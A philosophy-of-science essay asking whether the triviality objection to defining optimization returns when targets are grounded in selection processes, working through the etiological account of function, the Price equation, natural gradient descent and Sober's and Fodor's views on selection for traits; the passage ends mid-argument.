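# Does the Triviality Objection to Optimization Recur for Selection Processes?

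## What is the triviality objection, and why appeal to a selection process?

In mathematics, optimization means finding the input that makes a function as large or as small as possible. Biologists, engineers and philosophers also use the word more loosely, for anything that steers toward a target. Such a system tends to end up in one of a small set of states, from many starting points and despite disturbances. A thermostat brings a room to twenty degrees whether the room began hot or cold, and does so again after someone opens a window. People also describe organisms and trained neural networks as optimizing in this sense. These descriptions are informative only if there is some way of saying what the target is.

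The triviality objection holds that there is always a way of saying it, and that this is the trouble. Take any process, wait until it has finished, and call the outcome M. Then define a function:

F(x) = 1 if x = M, and F(x) = 0 otherwise.

Because M is the only maximum of F, the process that produced M has maximized F. If M is the exact spot where a rolling rock came to rest, then the rock has optimized its position. If M is the exact list of numbers inside a trained neural network, then no network can score higher on F. The construction works for any outcome because it doesn't depend on how M came about. F is a post-hoc target, meaning that nobody can state it without referring to the outcome that occurred. If post-hoc targets count, then every system is an optimizer, and calling a system one conveys nothing about it.

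The same trick works almost as easily on a system's whole behaviour, including what it would do in circumstances that never arise. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, which maximizes a utility function (a numerical score over outcomes) that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does in each situation. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) turns the point into a theorem. It describes a system by its policy, a rule that gives its response, possibly a random one, to every sequence of inputs it might receive. An observer then attributes to the system a goal and a set of beliefs about its surroundings, and the attribution is permissible if no other policy would have a better chance of reaching that goal in those surroundings. Every system admits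 at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial, and for every deterministic policy, some attribution makes that policy the unique best one. This attribution uses the same trick as F, applied to behaviour instead of a final state, by crediting the system with the belief that any departure from what it actually does would permanently remove all chance of success.

Researchers who want a formal definition of optimization treat the triviality objection as an unsolved problem. *Defining optimization*, one group's statement of its research aims, lists "trivial optimization" among the difficult cases.

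One defence is to require that the function be named in advance. In *if it looks like utility maximizer and quacks like utility*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a participant replies that a critic can always find a function that matches the result, so either the function has to come first or there must be an independent test for which functions qualify. Naming the function first is a sensible rule for experimenters, but the heart seems to have a target even though nobody named one before hearts existed. A comment in the same discussion hints at another defence, observing that the common and reliable cases of maximization involve evolutionary fitness, money or the chance of winning an election, and that each of these goes with some process of selection.

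### The appeal to selection

A selection process keeps, copies or modifies variants in a way that depends on their properties. Natural selection is the best-known case. Organisms in a population differ, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and some of the differences affect how many offspring an organism has. Over generations, the variants that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common, without anyone having to intend or foresee it.

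The heart shows how such a history might supply a target. A heart pumps blood, makes a thumping sound, and adds a few hundred grams to the body's weight. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) explains that evolution gives a reason to single out the pumping, because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and so helped bring today's hearts into existence, while the thumping contributed nothing. A heart's function is the effect that explains why hearts exist.

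Philosophers call this the etiological account, from the Greek word for cause. Larry Wright gave it its classic form in 1973. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) reports his analysis, the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

(a) X is there because it does Z, and
(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Wright meant the formula to cover more than biology, and its breadth drew objections. Later writers, including Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, tied the "because" in (a) to a history of selection. In *Functions*, published twenty years after Wright's article, Godfrey-Smith (1993) described much of the intervening literature as a refinement of Wright's idea, including work by people who resisted that description. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contrasts this etiological approach with a forward-looking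 one, which analyses functions by what a trait is disposed to do for its bearer.

The etiological account is attractive here because it meets three requirements that a post-hoc target cannot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers commonly want an account of function to explain why the trait is present, to separate functions from lucky usefulness (noses hold up spectacles, but that is not their function), and to allow for malfunction. The last requirement matters most. On the etiological account, a heart that pumps badly is malfunctioning because earlier hearts were selected for pumping well. Under F nothing ever fails, so even a diseased heart scores a perfect 1 for doing exactly what it does.

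1000-Word Philosophy raises the worry that ancestral history may not bear on the present organ at all, since my heart's supposed goal is to pump my blood, but selection acted on hearts that pumped other people's blood. An etiological theorist can answer that functions belong first to kinds of organ, and to a particular heart as a copy within the lineage. This answer requires a commitment about which lineage and which kind, but ordinary biology makes the same sort of commitment when it classifies a diseased heart as a heart.

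The second main case is the training of neural networks. A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Suppose an engineer wants one that labels photographs as showing cats or dogs. She collects photographs whose labels she already knows, and she writes a loss function, which scores the network's outputs so that worse answers get higher numbers. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the network gives a cat photograph a 50 percent chance of being a cat, the loss on that photograph is about 0.69; at 90 percent it is about 0.11. The training program then works out, for each parameter, which direction of change would reduce the average loss, and moves all of them a small step that way:

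θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η is a small positive number that sets the step size. The formula is the update rule for gradient descent. After many steps the network usually labels the training photographs well, and it may label other photographs well too.

Several authors describe gradient descent in terms of selection, even though it modifies a single network instead of breeding from a population. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) presents the parameters as moving along the slope of a fixed error landscape, comparable to a simple form of biologists' fitness landscapes. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random starting weights as the initial variation, with gradient descent strengthening the patterns that reduce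 error and weakening the rest. The same paper calls the process highly directed. This is a real difference from biology, where mutations are not biased toward what would be useful.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses the comparison to extend the etiological account to machines. The paper is concerned with teleosemantics, the theory, associated with Millikan and Neander, that what a mental state represents depends on the function of the system that produces it. It proposes that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss during training, much as a trait gets its function from its role in the survival of ancestors. This gives the intuitive verdict for the cat-and-dog classifier. Labelling the photographs correctly is like the heart's pumping, and labelling a cat "dog" is a mistake. Running the network also warms the processor, but the warmth did not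 affect the loss, so it is like the heart's thump. The paper concedes that mutation is random and weight updates are not, but sets the difference aside because in both cases "an underlying optimization process creates a clear sense of a goal".

The reply to the triviality objection is that a system's target is whatever its selection process selected for. The observer cannot choose the target after the fact, because the history has already happened. Even *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), which argues that teleosemantics cannot explain how representation first arose, grants that a biological function requires only the right history of selection and no prior interpretation of the system.

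### How the objection returns

The difficulty is the phrase "selected for". It ascribes something to the process that looks a good deal like a target. Call this the process's criterion, to keep it apart from the target of the thing produced. The objection can then start again one level up:

1. A system's target is borrowed from the criterion of the selection process that produced it.
2. The criterion of any selection process can be redescribed as "whatever survived".
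3. So the appeal to selection has not fixed the system's target.

Premise 2 can be supported without any new formal tools. Let K be the function that gives 1 to every variant the process kept and 0 to every variant it discarded. Natural selection maximized K no matter which variants survived. But the hearts of the surviving lineages both pumped blood and made a thumping sound, and K doesn't distinguish between the two effects. For the classifier, K gives 1 to the final list of parameters and 0 to every other list. If K is the criterion, premise 1 implies that the network's target is to have exactly the parameters it has. The network meets that target even when it labels a cat as a dog, so the wrong label no longer counts as a mistake, just as a heart that fails to pump no longer counts as malfunctioning.

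Looking for a further process to fix the criterion of this one doesn't obviously help. One could say that the purposes of the engineer who chose the loss function settle what training selects for. But her purposes also have a history, which runs back through her upbringing to natural selection, and each stage of it admits its own version of K. There is no further selector above natural selection to fix its criterion. So some process must have a criterion that doesn't depend on another selection process, or none of the targets below it is fixed.

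However, the numbered argument has a gap between 2 and 3, because a criterion that can be redescribed may still have been fixed. Premise 2 can mean at least three things, and whether the gap closes depends on which is intended.

The premise may mean only that a redescription exists. On that reading it is true, as K proves, but harmless. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* lays out a parallel argument about agents, due to the AI researcher Rohin Shah: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. The conclusion follows, but the second step assumes that goal-directed behaviour differs from other behaviour, so the argument cannot show that there is no difference. In the same way, the existence of K shows that "this process selected for something"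 is too easily true to be worth claiming, but it does not show that "this process selected for pumping" is trivial.

A much stronger claim is that no redescription is better than any other. If "whatever survived" is as good a statement of the criterion as "pumping blood", then there is no fact for the target to borrow, and 3 follows. But the availability of K doesn't establish this claim, which needs its own argument. For individual systems, at least, descriptions in terms of goals do seem to differ in quality. *Agents and Devices* (2018) considers a falling stone that "wants to reach the ground". This description leaves unexplained why the stone follows a parabola, which Newtonian physics predicts directly. For the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo, the goal description is better, because "it wants to win at the game of go" is short, while a mechanical description is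 mostly an enormous list of weights. *seq rerun aiming at the target*, another LessWrong discussion, responds similarly to the suggestion that flowing water is optimizing for where it ends up, pointing out that gravity explains both the water and the planets. These examples don't establish that criteria can be ranked as systems can. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework does not yet provide a way to call one attribution better than another, though they suspect that the trivial ones will rarely if ever be fruitful. A defender of the objection may also say that a ranking by convenience of prediction reflects the needs of whoever is predicting.

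The premise may also mean that we cannot know which description is right. Hearts that pump have always thumped, so we can't tell from a list of survivors whether hearts were selected for pumping or for thumping. Machine learning has a similar problem. McGregor and colleagues note that inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour is famously underspecified, even when the environment is known. But there can be a fact about which description is right even if we can't know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of theropod dinosaurs, whose early feathers may have served for visual display or for regulating temperature. The researchers it quotes want more information, which would be odd if there were no fact to discover. On this reading, it follows at most that some targets are unknown, perhaps permanently.

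### What a successful reply has to provide

The version of the objection worth answering is therefore that all descriptions of a criterion are equally good. Answering it requires a criterion that K cannot match, and K's failures indicate what such a criterion would need.

It must be possible to state the criterion without referring to the outcome. K fails this condition because the only way to find out what K is is to run the process to the end and see what is left. "Leaves more offspring" and "gives the correct label a higher probability" meet it, since someone can understand them without knowing which animals or parameters will survive. Writing the criterion down beforehand is one way to meet the condition, but alignment researchers dispute whether an explicit objective is needed, and the example of the heart suggests that we should not require one.

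The criterion must not only be stated without reference to the outcome, but also support claims about what would have happened under other conditions. A lucky guesser could write down the classifier's final parameters before training began, which would meet the requirement in the LessWrong discussion that the function be named in advance. But the guess would be a poor account of what training selects for, because the same procedure would have produced different parameters from different photographs. By contrast, if hearts were selected for pumping, then silent hearts that pumped would have done as well as noisy ones, and animals whose hearts thumped without pumping would have died. The criterion "whatever survived" implies neither of these things. The philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection of things and selection for properties is based on this difference.

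Finally, the criterion must not depend on the observer's interests. A doctor with a stethoscope has excellent reasons to care about the heart's thump, but those reasons don't show that selection favoured it. Other cases are harder. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* cites Neander's treatment of toads, which have perceptual states that fire in response to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with these states caught more flies, and Neander concludes that the states represent small, dark, moving things. Someone else might say that selection favoured detecting flies, or detecting food. Each description can be stated without knowing which toads survived, and each supports some claims about what would have happened otherwise. If only a biologist's research interests decide between them, then the toad's target still depends on the observer, and the appeal to selection has only made that dependence harder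 to see.

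## Can every selection process be redescribed as selecting for whatever survived?

K, the function that assigns 1 to whatever a process kept and 0 to whatever it discarded, is crude. But the more refined mathematics that scientists use for selection and for learning also readily allows post-hoc criteria. If it ruled them out, that would partly answer the objection.

### Sorting books with the Price equation

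George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published an equation in 1970 that biologists now use to define selection. It compares two collections, usually a generation of parents and their offspring:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

z is any numerical trait, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from parents to offspring. Fitness, w, is the number of offspring a parent contributes, and w̄ is its average. The covariance Cov(w, z), which biologists call the selection term, is the average of w times z, minus the product of their averages. It is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. In the last term, Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring, and E is an average over parents. This transmission term covers changes that don't come from some parents leaving more offspring than others.

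Suppose that a 10 cm plant leaves one offspring, a 20 cm plant leaves three, and every offspring is 1 cm shorter than its parent. Average fitness is 2. The covariance between fitness and height is 35 − (2 × 15) = 5, and the transmission term is −2. Their sum is 3, which divided by average fitness gives a rise of 1.5 cm in average height. Direct counting gives the same result, since the parents average 15 cm and the four offspring average 16.5 cm.

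The agreement is guaranteed because the offspring average is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄, and subtracting z̄ and multiplying by w̄ gives the two terms on the right. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) stresses that the equation rests on definitions alone, with no assumptions about genes or mechanisms, which is why it applies so widely. Price wanted that breadth. In *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), written around 1971 and published after his death, he counts as selection the growth of well-formed crystals while irregular ones dissolve, the survival of teeth and pottery in the ground, and Mussorgsky's choice of which pictures to set to music. He also counts taking one book from a bookcase, where the chosen book has a fitness of 1 and every other book has 0.

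An owner keeps two of five books, so average fitness w is 0.4. If the trait z is "was kept", it equals 1 for the two kept books and 0 for the rest. The average of w times z is 0.4 and the product of their averages is 0.16, so the covariance is 0.24. The transmission term is zero because the kept books don't change. Dividing the covariance by average fitness gives a change of 0.6, which matches the rise in the average of z from 0.4 to 1. By the equation's definition, there has been selection for having been kept.

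These numbers would be the same if the owner had kept the two dullest books or the two nearest the door. If she keeps a fraction p of any collection, the covariance is p(1 − p), which is positive unless she keeps everything or nothing. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) covers parents that leave different numbers of offspring. If the trait is fitness itself, the covariance is the variance in fitness, which is never negative.

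If a trait can be specified beforehand, the claim that a process selected for it can be wrong, unlike the claim that it selected for "was kept". Suppose the books have 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 pages, and the owner keeps the ones with 200 and 400. The average length is 300 pages before and after, so the covariance between length and being kept is zero, and the suggestion that she favoured long books is wrong.

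Requiring that books have the property before the sorting would exclude "was kept", but not a property that lists the survivors' titles. If the survivors are *Emma* and *Dracula*, then "is a copy of *Emma* or *Dracula*" was true of them before the sorting, and its covariance with fitness is also 0.24.

Price did exclude "random selection". On his definition, selection in relation to a property requires the amounts kept to be non-randomly related to that property. Yet if the owner had drawn the same two titles from a hat, the figure would still be 0.24. Gardner describes a remedy, which is to replace the number of offspring a parent actually left with the number it could expect to leave, averaged over everything that might have happened. Before the draw, every book has an expected fitness of 0.4, and because this value is the same for all the books, it doesn't covary with anything, including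 the list of titles. Biologists rely on the same distinction when lightning strikes one of two identical twins. Kimbrough (1980) observes in *The concepts of fitness and selection in evolutionary biology* that they attribute the death to chance, because selection cannot distinguish between genetically identical organisms.

Expected fitness therefore distinguishes a lottery from a choice. But we need to know about the hat to calculate it, and a list of survivors doesn't include that information. Using expected fitness also doesn't rule out post-hoc criteria when luck played no part. If the owner was always going to keep *Emma* and *Dracula*, their expected fitness is 1, the covariance for the list of titles is again 0.24, and we still don't know what she liked about the two books.

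Some critics conclude that the Price equation is empty. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs exactly this information, and that the equation is meant to define selection, while prediction requires a model with further assumptions. *The problem with the price equation* (2020) argues that the equation's generality makes its terms meaningless, although they do have a meaning in some simple linear models. The regress doesn't depend on who is right, because both sides treat the equation as an identity, and an identity that holds for every trait gives no reason to prefer "pumps blood" to "thumps" or "survived".

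Price's essay contains a milder version of this difficulty. A prospector who picks out rocks by their golden colour will also collect silver if the two metals occur together, and both metals will covary with being picked. Price calls gold the primary criterion because it directly influences the picking, but covariance alone doesn't show that causal influence. Philosophers disagree about what else we need before we can read the terms of the Price equation causally. Glymour (2026), for example, criticizes a recent proposal by Okasha and Otsuka in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*.

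### From sorting to learning

Frank's paper extends the equation to training, where there is no population to sort. When there are several traits, the selection term becomes a matrix multiplied by a list of slopes. Each slope measures how much fitness rises with one trait, and the matrix records how much the traits vary, separately and together. Many learning algorithms have the same form, but their designers choose the matrix, whereas in biology it comes from the population. Frank calls the matrix a metric because it rescales distances, and so affects how far and in which direction a given set of slopes moves the parameters.

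Metrics matter because "the steepest way down" has no meaning until someone has settled how to measure distance. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, illustrate this with a mountaineer who plans the steepest route by drawing a line at right angles to the contours on a map. If a wicked hotelier has supplied a sheared map, the right angles fall in different places and she plans a different route. Ordinary gradient descent uses the familiar Euclidean distance. Natural gradient descent allows others:

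g = −M⁻¹∇L

Here g is the direction the parameters move in, ∇L is the slope of the loss, and M is the metric. M must be symmetric and positive definite, meaning x·Mx > 0 for every nonzero x, so that every movement has a positive length. If M is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to ordinary gradient descent.

Any rule of this form lowers the loss, provided that its steps are small. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, prove a converse. Take any update g and any loss L that the update lowers, and write y for −∇L, the direction of ordinary gradient descent. To say that g lowers L is to say that y·g > 0, or that the two directions form an acute angle. The theorem states that a metric M with Mg = y then always exists, which is the formula above rearranged. The proof constructs it:

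M = yyᵀ/(y·g) + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ

The entry of yyᵀ in row i and column j is yᵢyⱼ. The vectors uᵢ, one fewer than the number of parameters, span the directions perpendicular to g. Mg = y because every uᵢ term is zero, since uᵢ·g = 0, and the first term gives y(y·g)/(y·g) = y. M is positive definite because x·Mx is a sum of squares that are all zero only when x is zero. Shoji and colleagues also show that every metric with Mg = y has this form.

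They take the result to support the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. But the construction doesn't depend on where the loss L came from. An engineer could have written it into the program, or someone could have made it up after the program had finished, so long as the updates lowered it. The construction also isn't specific to learning. McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux, in *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, had already shown that, under mild technical conditions, any system with a quantity that never increases can be written as a matrix times the slope of that quantity. One of their examples is a particle slowed by friction, where the quantity is energy.

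### A training run with two descriptions

Consider a model with two parameters and the written loss

L(θ) = ½(θ₁² + 4θ₂²),

which is smallest at (0, 0). Its slope at any point is (θ₁, 4θ₂). Start ordinary gradient descent at (2, 1), where the slope is (2, 4). A step of size 1/4 moves the parameters to (1.5, 0). There the slope is (1.5, 0), and a step of size 1/3 moves them to (1, 0). The engineer then stops the run, perhaps because she has run out of money.

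Someone who sees only where the run ended might propose that the process was selecting for (1, 0). K would express this, but K is flat everywhere except at one point and so has no slope to follow. A smoother function with the same optimum is half the squared distance to the endpoint:

P(θ) = ½((θ₁ − 1)² + θ₂²)

Both losses fall at each step:

| Parameters | Written loss L | Post-hoc loss P |
|---|---|---|
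| (2, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| (1.5, 0) | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |

The theorem now supplies the metric. At the start, the update is g = (−2, −4). The slope of P is (1, 1), so y = (−1, −1) and y·g = 6. The vector u = (2, −1) is at right angles to g. The formula gives

M = (1/6) [[25, −11], [−11, 7]]

with the rows in the inner brackets. Multiplying M by g gives (1/6)(−50 + 44, 22 − 28) = (−1, −1), which is y, as required. At the second point, g = (−1.5, 0) and y = (−0.5, 0), and the metric [[1/3, 0], [0, 1]] does the same job. So the run was ordinary gradient descent on L, and it was also natural gradient descent on P, whose minimum is the place where the money ran out.

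Another alternative besides P is half the squared distance to (−100, 0). It also falls at both steps, and the update meets the theorem's condition both times. The same run is therefore natural gradient descent towards a point it never came near. The metric accounts for the difference between the direction the parameters moved and the direction in which the chosen loss falls fastest.

Surace and colleagues found the complementary problem in neuroscience, where researchers often propose that the brain follows the gradient of some cost function. Different metrics give different paths for the same cost function. In one example, the cost function is (x − 1)² and x starts at 2. Gradient descent on x and gradient descent on the square root of x, translated back into x, both approach 1. By the time the first has covered about 63 percent of the distance, the second has covered about 99 percent. Neither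 the cost function nor the metric can be inferred from the path alone, although together they determine it.

### Where the redescription stops working

The theorem requires only that the update lowers the chosen loss. If the update raises the loss, no metric exists, because a positive definite M would require y·g = g·Mg > 0. As y·g shrinks towards zero, so that the parameters move almost along a contour of the loss, the entries of M grow without limit.

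Shoji and colleagues relax the condition in several ways. If a loss sometimes rises but is always lower after some fixed interval, its running average falls steadily, and the theorem applies to that average. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits by feedback alignment, which sends error signals back through fixed random connections instead of computing the true gradient. The loss fluctuated while its average fell, and they calculated a metric relating the updates to the gradient. For random updates, the result holds for the average update if the steps are small enough. Large steps on a loss with an irregular shape require a substitute for the slope that depends on both ends of the step, so the description of a step includes where it landed. Shoji and colleagues conjecture that any series of updates with an overall improvement can be rewritten as natural gradient descent,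 but they have not proved it in full generality.

The condition does little to constrain someone who can choose the loss afterwards, because nearly any finite run descends some loss function. One can construct such a function by assigning each point in the run the number of steps remaining, which falls by one at every step. As long as the run never visits the same point twice, one can fit a smooth function through those values that slopes the right way at each point. Distance to the endpoint does not work as the loss if the run took a detour, because the parameters at some stage moved away from where they finished.

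The exception is a process that returns to an earlier state. If it moves from A to B to C and back to A, a function that fell at every step would have to be lower at A than it was at A, which is impossible for any fixed function of the state. This matters in biology because some populations cycle. In physics, a frictionless pendulum also repeats its swing forever at constant energy. McLachlan and colleagues can write its motion as a matrix times the gradient of the energy, but the matrix rotates the gradient by 90 degrees, so the pendulum moves along an energy contour instead of descending.

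Even this obstacle disappears if the loss may depend on time. Shoji and colleagues handle losses that change during learning by treating time as an extra parameter that increases at a rate of 1. Their construction then also allows the loss to be minus the elapsed time. Every process lowers this loss, so the pendulum and the cycling population also count as natural gradient descent. Since the description fits any process once time is added as a parameter, it gives no information about a particular one.

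A more serious limit is that P can't be used to predict the outcome, because it depends on the outcome just as K does. To work out the outcome in advance, one follows the written loss. The metric M is no more independent, because calculating it at a point requires g, the step that M and P are supposed to account for. Frank makes a similar distinction for selection. In a purely descriptive use of the Price equation, fitness is defined as a type's new frequency divided by its old one, so the "rule for change" comes from the outcome and can't get it wrong. In what he calls a deductive use, someone calculates the new frequencies from the old ones and a performance function, so the result can be wrong.

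Once the run is over, P does have implications for other runs, but most of them are false. The same two steps take any starting point (a, b) to (a/2, 0). A run from (4, 1) would have ended at (2, 0), and a run from (0.5, 0) would have ended at (0.25, 0), farther from (1, 0) than it began. A defender of P could choose a new post-hoc loss for each starting point, but then the procedure would have no single criterion. The defender could instead combine all the outcomes in one elaborate function. Whether that function's length would count against it is a separate question.

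### Which reading of the regress this supports

If premise 2 of the regress means only that a "whatever survived" redescription always exists, these results support it, and more strongly than K did. The redescription can be a trait in the equation that biologists use to define selection, or a loss that falls at every step of a training run. But the regress needs more than the existence of a redescription. Kimbrough's reply to the charge that evolutionary theory is a tautology applies here. It is true by definition that gene frequencies will change if selection occurs and nothing counterbalances it, but a theory that also says selection has often occurred isn't empty, because that second claim is not true by definition. Likewise, "the owner kept what she kept" is true by definition, while "she favoured long books" could have been true and, in the example, was false.

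The regress would follow if the premise meant that no redescription is better than any other, but neither formal result establishes this. The Price equation accepts any trait and the theorem accepts any metric, so both leave open the choices that would distinguish one description from another. Once someone fixes the metric on independent grounds, the descriptions are no longer interchangeable. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the loss P implies that the parameters should first have moved in the direction (−1, −1), but they moved in the direction (−2, −4). Surace and colleagues note that, for a known metric, one can systematically check whether a pattern of movement follows the gradient of any function, and some patterns do not. Shoji and colleagues simulate a simple system whose motion is not the ordinary gradient of any function and becomes a natural gradient only when the metric may vary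 to fit it. A defender of the regress would have to argue that nothing independent ever fixes the metric, the relevant trait or the outcomes of other runs, which the mathematics does not settle.

The results better support the weaker reading, that one redescription may be right but we cannot know which. One finished run fits indefinitely many pairs of loss and metric, and a list of surviving books fits indefinitely many tastes. More evidence can reduce the number, since a few runs from other starting points would eliminate P, but it isn't always available. On one theory, the strength and reliability of a synapse follow a gradient. The measurements fit Euclidean distance, but Surace and colleagues doubt that there are enough data to exclude a metric based on the energy the cell uses for each change. The heart is a harder case, because nobody can rerun its evolution from a different ancestor.

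## Does causation separate what was selected for from what merely survived?

A finished run or a list of survivors fits many criteria because it records only what happened. Philosophers of biology usually try to choose among these criteria by asking why it happened. They propose that a process selects for a property when having that property causes things to be kept. This proposal came out of an older dispute over whether natural selection explains anything.

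### The tautology charge

Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, and Darwin adopted it in later editions of *On the Origin of Species*. Critics have asked ever since how to tell which organisms are the fittest. If they are the ones that survive, the phrase means that survivors survive, and no observation could count against it. This early form of the triviality objection equates fitness with realized fitness, which picks out the survivors after the fact, as K does.

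One response is to define fitness by how well an organism suits its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fitness calls this ecological fitness, but warns that it is hard to turn into a definition of "fitter than". A thick coat suits the cold and long legs suit open ground, but there is no obvious common scale for adding up the two advantages.

Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, proposed a different answer, called the propensity interpretation. They treat fitness as a disposition, like solubility. A sugar lump is soluble even if it never dissolves, and an organism has its expected fitness however many offspring it leaves. If a plant has an even chance of leaving four seedlings or none, its fitness is 2, even if hail kills it before it leaves any. The statement "the fitter plant left more seedlings" can therefore be false, and in any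 one season it often is.

It is still true by definition that fitter organisms tend to leave more offspring, roughly as soluble things tend to dissolve. Kimbrough's reply to the tautology charge applies here too, since someone still has to check whether dark moths in a particular wood have a higher expected number of offspring than pale ones.

Cooper's *Fitness and Explanation* reports philosopher of biology Alexander Rosenberg's objection that the propensity interpretation does not legitimize explanations in terms of natural selection. One reason for such a worry is that dispositions explain very little by themselves. Saying that dark moths left more offspring "because they were disposed to" is no better than saying, like Molière's doctor, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", or a power to cause sleep. A useful answer would explain how the moths' wing colour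 affected whether birds could see them against bark.

Other objections concern the arithmetic. Suppose one type of annual plant, A, leaves two offspring every year, while another, B, leaves one in dry years and three in wet years, which are equally common. The expected number of offspring is two for both. But over one dry year and one wet year, A multiplies by 4 and B only by 3. After ten years of each, A has multiplied about a million times and B about 59,000 times. So fitness can't be just the average number of offspring, and Beatty and Mills (by then Susan Finsen) later raised problems of this kind themselves. A measure of fitness can subtract something for variability, but how much depends on whether the weather affects all the plants together and on how many plants there are. Some philosophers conclude that no single formula will cover every case.

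These objections matter more to the definition of fitness than to the regress. Unlike K, every proposed formula can be stated without knowing who survives. But expected fitness is a property of a whole organism, so it can't separate the heart's pumping from its thumping, just as it couldn't show what the owner liked about the two books she kept.

### Sober's sorting toy

Elliott Sober drew the missing distinction in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection* (which shares its title with Price's essay), and *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) restates it briefly. There is selection of a trait T when individuals with T have a higher average fitness than individuals without it, whether or not T causes the difference. There is selection for T when having T causes organisms to survive and reproduce better than those with the alternatives present in the population.

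Sober illustrates the difference with a toy in which balls of three sizes, each size a different colour, fall through a stack of perforated disks. A simpler version, now common in discussion, uses marbles and a filter with round holes. Suppose there are ten round red marbles, and ten square blue ones that are too wide for the holes. Someone shakes the filter, and the round red marbles fall through.

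Every red marble passed and no blue one did, and the red marbles were also the round ones, so there was selection of red things and selection of round things. The Price equation gives both traits a covariance of 0.25 with passing. Changing one trait while keeping the other fixed shows the difference between them. A round marble painted blue would still pass, while a square marble painted red would get stuck. Being round causes a marble to pass and being red does not, so there was selection for roundness only. This was true during the first shake even if nobody ever repaints a marble, because the rim of a hole blocks corners whatever their colour.

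The test can't be applied to "being a survivor". It would require changing whether a marble is a survivor, leaving everything else about it alone, and then seeing whether it passes through the filter. But a marble becomes a survivor only by passing through the filter. The supposed cause and its effect are the same event, so we can't vary one to see whether the other changes, and "whatever survived" doesn't qualify as a candidate for what the filter selected for.

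Being on a list of the survivors, as with *Emma* and *Dracula*, doesn't cause survival either. Suppose the round marbles are numbered 1 to 10. A new round marble numbered 21 would pass without being on the list, and marble 3 would stick if somebody glued corners to it, even though it would still be on the list. But if an owner uses a list of titles to decide which books to keep, being on the list does cause a book to stay, and she has selected for being on it. This is the right result, because her list existed before the outcome and naming different books on it would have changed the outcome.

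Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes a less artificial case, in which two plant genotypes grow and reproduce identically under the same conditions. Someone scatters their seeds at random over a field where some patches contain lead, and by chance more seeds of the first genotype land on the lead. The second genotype then leaves more seeds. Under K, the second genotype is the winner, and the realized numbers covary with genotype, but natural selection has not occurred. The lead caused the difference, and swapping the genotypes between patches would have reversed the result.

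### Fodor's argument that nothing could make the distinction true

The philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor thought that the distinction between what was selected for and what merely survived could not do what Darwinians need it to do. The regress lacked a reason to think that no description of a natural criterion is better than the others, and his argument would supply one.

Fodor's *Against Darwinism* starts from the logical difference between selecting things and selecting for a property. If the round marbles are the red ones, then anyone who selects the round marbles selects the red ones, but someone who selects for roundness need not be selecting for redness. Philosophers call a context like "selects for ..." intensional (or opaque), meaning that replacing one description with another that picks out the same things can make a true sentence false. The standard example is "believes that ...".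 Fodor's frogs raise the same question as Neander's toads, which is whether natural selection selected for snapping at flies or for snapping at small black things. Nearly all the small black things in the air where the frogs live are flies, so snapping at flies and snapping at small black things have the same effect on fitness.

The obvious reply appeals to what would have happened elsewhere. In a world where the small black things were mostly pellets, frogs that snapped at them would have starved. Fodor accepts that the distinction depends on such counterfactuals, and asks what could make them true. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, lays out the argument for any two traits T and T* that occur in exactly the same organisms. With pumping and thumping in their places, it runs:

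1. If there was selection for pumping and not for thumping, then various counterfactuals are true, for example that silent hearts that pumped would have spread.
2. If those counterfactuals are true, then either selection is the work of a mind or there are laws about selection for traits.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no laws about selection for traits.
5. So it is false that there was selection for pumping and not for thumping.

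Fodor uses the example of Granny, who breeds zinnias to sell at the market, to explain why it is appealing to invoke a mind. The zinnias that fetch the best prices happen to have elaborate roots. Granny still selects for market value and not for roots, because she has the price in mind, and we can say what she would do if the best sellers had short roots. He thinks that people who talk of Mother Nature, selfish genes and blind watchmakers treat natural selection as if it also had something in mind, and that they have no right to do so.

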